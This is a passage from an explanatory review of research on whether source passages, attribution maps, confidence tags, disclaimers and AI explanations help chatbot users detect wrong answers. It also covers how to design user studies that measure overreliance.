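Methods can also give different results because they address different questions. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A map explaining how the model predicted "noir" can reasonably highlight "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely, but a map showing which English word "noir" translates should highlight "black".

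Nguyen proposes that researchers publish five choices with every map, together called an attribution contract:

- the number they are explaining, such as the probability of a word
- what they hold fixed
- which part of the output they are explaining
- how the model generates text
- which parts of the text can receive credit.

In 120 short factual answers from one model, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit and the user's question 25%. Formatting markers received most of the rest. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a map that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen assigned credit only to the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt words changed.

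Explaining a word's probability and explaining the logarithm of that probability produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.47, although the two numbers rise and fall together. All these results come from integrated gradients, so other methods may be more or less sensitive to such choices.

### What removal and highlighting can't settle

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. A change in the answer may then come from the altered meaning instead of the missing fact. ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences each time, so many of its test inputs are unlike anything a user would send. Blanking out single words can produce even stranger text.

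The scores are hard to interpret. When Llama 3 70B answered that the musician Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, ContextCite gave the sentence with the album's release date a score of 7.96. Some readers might take this for a rating out of ten, and few would guess that it is a change in log-odds. It means the fitted model predicts that including the sentence multiplies the odds of Llama making the statement by nearly 3,000.

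Shading would hide the number, but people could still misread the map. If a chatbot could give the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening date without the encyclopedia page, a faithful display might leave the page unmarked, and a reader could easily conclude that the page doesn't support the date. Sun and colleagues tested their highlights with automated measures but not with people.

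## How can such an interface be built and tested so that it helps people catch errors?

A display can halve overreliance without making people more accurate, if it also leads them to reject more right answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Without a display, people accept 60 of the right answers and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves them with the right one, so they are correct 60 + 10 = 70 times. With a display, they accept only 10 of the wrong answers but also only 50 of the right ones, so they are still correct 50 + 20 = 70 times.

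People score the same with and without the display only because the chatbot is right 70% of the time. At the same acceptance rates, the display would raise their score from about 60 to 69 if the chatbot was right half the time, and lower it from about 80 to 71 if it was right 90% of the time. Even at 70%, the display is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, because total harm then falls from 110 units to 70.

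### Disclaimers, highlights and unstated answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers assigned good and bad advice at random, so the advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

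One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one of three changes:

- a disclaimer at the end, beginning "Remember to verify this information"
- red shading on tokens with a probability below about 0.37, and pink on those below about 0.61
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

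| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Unstated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| First rate divided by second | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and unstated answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. There was a similar trade-off in the jar task, where leaving out the last step cut the share of estimates that moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, and the share that moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%.

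The disclaimer on the logic questions was the only change that significantly raised the ratio in the last row, which Bo and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance. This is weak evidence that disclaimers work. The p-value was 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers compared this ratio twelve times across the two tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. Their tests also appear to be one-sided, because two groups with identical rates get a p-value of about 0.5 instead of 1. A two-sided test would give the disclaimer a p-value of about 0.08.

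The ratio is also biased towards caution. In the 100-answer example, it rises from 1.29 to 2.14 even though people make the same number of correct decisions. Someone who accepted only 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones would score 5.

None of the changes significantly affected final accuracy on the logic questions. Participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. Their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. People also took longer with highlighting or when the answer was not stated.

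A disclaimer is easy to add, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that never changes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnoses. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited.

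### PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe a more ambitious tool for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. It sets the claims in an answer beside the claims and evidence in the papers:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model lists the claims in each paper. A program then finds sentences in the paper that resemble each claim, to serve as its evidence.
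2. When the chatbot answers, a language model splits the answer into claims.
3. The model picks out the paper claims that are relevant to the question and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.
4. The screen shows the paired claims on teal cards with their evidence, and relevant claims that the answer omitted on red cards. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

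The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence showed the original text from the paper.

| | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
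|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust in the model and usability fell significantly, but people's confidence and the amount they edited the model's text barely changed.

Time pressure probably contributed to this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another participant found the interface cluttered on a small laptop.

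However, the amount of editing is a poor measure of whether people caught errors. Correcting a wrong crew size changes one word in 300, and a complete rewrite counts as low reliance even if it adds mistakes. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts or score the edited versions, so PaperTrail may have helped people make better edits without making more of them.

The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. PaperTrail shows relevant claims that an answer leaves out in red, and even a good short answer leaves out some. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because the system was too slow for them to use properly.

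Both interfaces in the PaperTrail experiment showed readers the supporting excerpt, so the results don't count against showing it. The experiment tested whether a detailed map of claims adds anything when the excerpt is already one click away. In a 20-minute session, the map made readers more cautious and the interface more cluttered, with no measured benefit.

### Passages, whole articles and AI explanations

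*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on excerpts. In the experiment, 162 people judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

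| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last two rows are estimates, calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates and the 30% share of wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy weren't significant, so a researcher who reported only accuracy and speed might recommend the explanations. But people who read the explanations missed most of the errors. They still scored well overall because they accepted nearly everything and most of the answers were right.

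The comparison is somewhat biased against explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer. An explanation that gave the case for and against the answer might have done less harm.

For lists and summaries, people judged answers less accurately with the paragraphs than with the whole article, although the difference wasn't significant after correction. A few paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary. A single relevant paragraph could expose some wrong answers, such as Alberta in place of Scotland. Other answers mixed true and false details. One correctly said that putting out food for predators helped a threatened bird to breed, but gave false figures, so readers had to compare the numbers to catch the error.

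Irons and colleagues left out people who didn't open the material, so their results don't show how many readers would look at a passage. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) placed two documents inside the interface, where participants could open them without leaving the page. The 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Of them, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on hard factual questions, people clicked a source for about a quarter of the answers that had one.

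Easier access probably explains some of that difference, but the task also encouraged people to look at the documents. Participants had to decide whether the AI was reliable, and reading them was the obvious way to find out. The study had no comparison group with ordinary links, so it doesn't measure how much the placement helped.

Explanations made people less thorough, with 55% to 57% opening every document, compared with 83% of people who had no explanation. Yet people with explanations didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, and some participants noticed when an explanation didn't match them. Explanations may therefore be safer when the evidence is next to them.

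Changing only the style of an answer looks less useful. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether the justifications that models write help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly with language models as the raters. Adding relevant outside information to the justification helped, but rephrasing it or matching its tone to the model's confidence didn't. However, Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to the model's confidence helped human readers, so it's still unclear whether matching works.

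### What should designers build?

The best evidence is for showing the passage that supports a claim. Beside a claim about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, for example, a chatbot could quote the sentence that gives the year 1932, with the surrounding sentences and a link to the full page. Readers of a summary also need an easy way to open the whole document. Researchers have not yet tested whether quoted passages help people who use a chatbot for their own purposes and are free to ignore the quotes.

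The other three recommendations are proposals. They respond to known problems, but none of the experiments described here tested them as a remedy.

Chatbots could mark claims that have no supporting source. The label "No source found" would be more accurate than a red warning, since an unsupported claim can still be true. The program that adds the labels will make mistakes. If each answer has 20 claims, 5 of them unsupported, and the program judges 90% of each kind correctly, then over ten answers it will on average miss 5 of the 50 unsupported claims and wrongly mark 15 of the 150 supported ones. Since readers may take unmarked text as approved, the display should distinguish claims the program found support for from claims it didn't check.

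An interface should explain what its confidence figure refers to. A note such as "We estimate an 85% chance that this answer is right. We have not checked it against a source" would rule out three of the four meanings that chatbot users gave in interviews. For the note to be true, the company must first measure how often answers with that tag are right. The note also suits a short answer better than a page of mixed claims. There is some reason to doubt that such notes help, because when Li and colleagues told people that an AI's confidence was biased, those people ignored more of its good advice.

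An attention map belongs in a tool for people who study or debug models. Its label should identify it as a diagnostic and give the layer and the method of averaging, for example, "Diagnostic: average attention in layer 20. Dark words may not have affected the answer." An ordinary chatbot can leave the map out, since there is no good evidence that it would help users catch errors.

### How should researchers test a display?

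To test whether passages beside claims help its users, a company needs both right and wrong answers. It also needs one group that sees the answers with no display, as Villavicencio and colleagues had, and another that sees a sham display, which looks the same but contains no useful information. For passages, the sham could be text from an unrelated page, much as Ding and colleagues used random citations. If the sham works as well as the real display, the benefit comes from the display's presence and not its content.

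Sham confidence tags for a control group can be made by shuffling the real tags among the answers, so that both groups see the same set of numbers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) instead used random numbers between 0 and 100% as a control. Such numbers average 50%, while models usually state much higher confidence, so the random tags might make people warier just because the numbers are lower.

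Deciding what share of the test answers should be wrong is harder. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a participant who sees 20 answers will see about one error, which is too few to learn much from. Researchers can include more errors as long as they report separately how often participants accept right answers and wrong answers. Readers can then estimate the results at the chatbot's real error rate, though only roughly, because people may become more suspicious when errors are common.

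Reporting only overall accuracy can hide how often wrong advice leads people to abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. But when a doctor's first answer was right and the model's advice was wrong, the doctor resisted the advice only 64.6% of the time.

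Blanchard and colleagues recommend separately measuring whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Researchers often combine these measures. Checking has two parts, because someone can open the right passage and still miss the error. For the passage display, the company could ask participants how likely each answer is to be right, record which passages they open, ask them to point out any error, and then record their decision. The questions about doubt and errors may prompt people to check, so some participants should be asked only for their decision.

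Satisfaction ratings can't replace measuring people's decisions, because they can miss differences in how much explanations help. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security, the state pension. One group received real explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits. A third received none. On a later test without help, people were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. But the groups given real and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. The same researchers found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025).

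Researchers should also record how long people take, but keep time separate from accuracy. If the two were combined into correct judgements per minute, the AI explanations that Irons and colleagues tested would score higher than both the passages and the full articles, even though people who read the explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

The interface has to be tested with people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected 2,730 judgements on whether written explanations of energy forecasts improve decisions, and found no gain in accuracy. All the judgements came from the same two language models that had written the explanations. Testing with models may be an inexpensive way to discard weak designs before a user study, but people may read more slowly, skip the text or have knowledge that the models lack.

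Even a good user study can't show whether the model used the passage shown beside its claim. That requires a separate technical test, such as removing the passage from the model's input to see whether the claim changes. A passage that a program found after the model answered could help people catch errors and still fail this test. The company could keep the display, but it should label the passage "A source that supports this claim" rather than "Where this answer came from".
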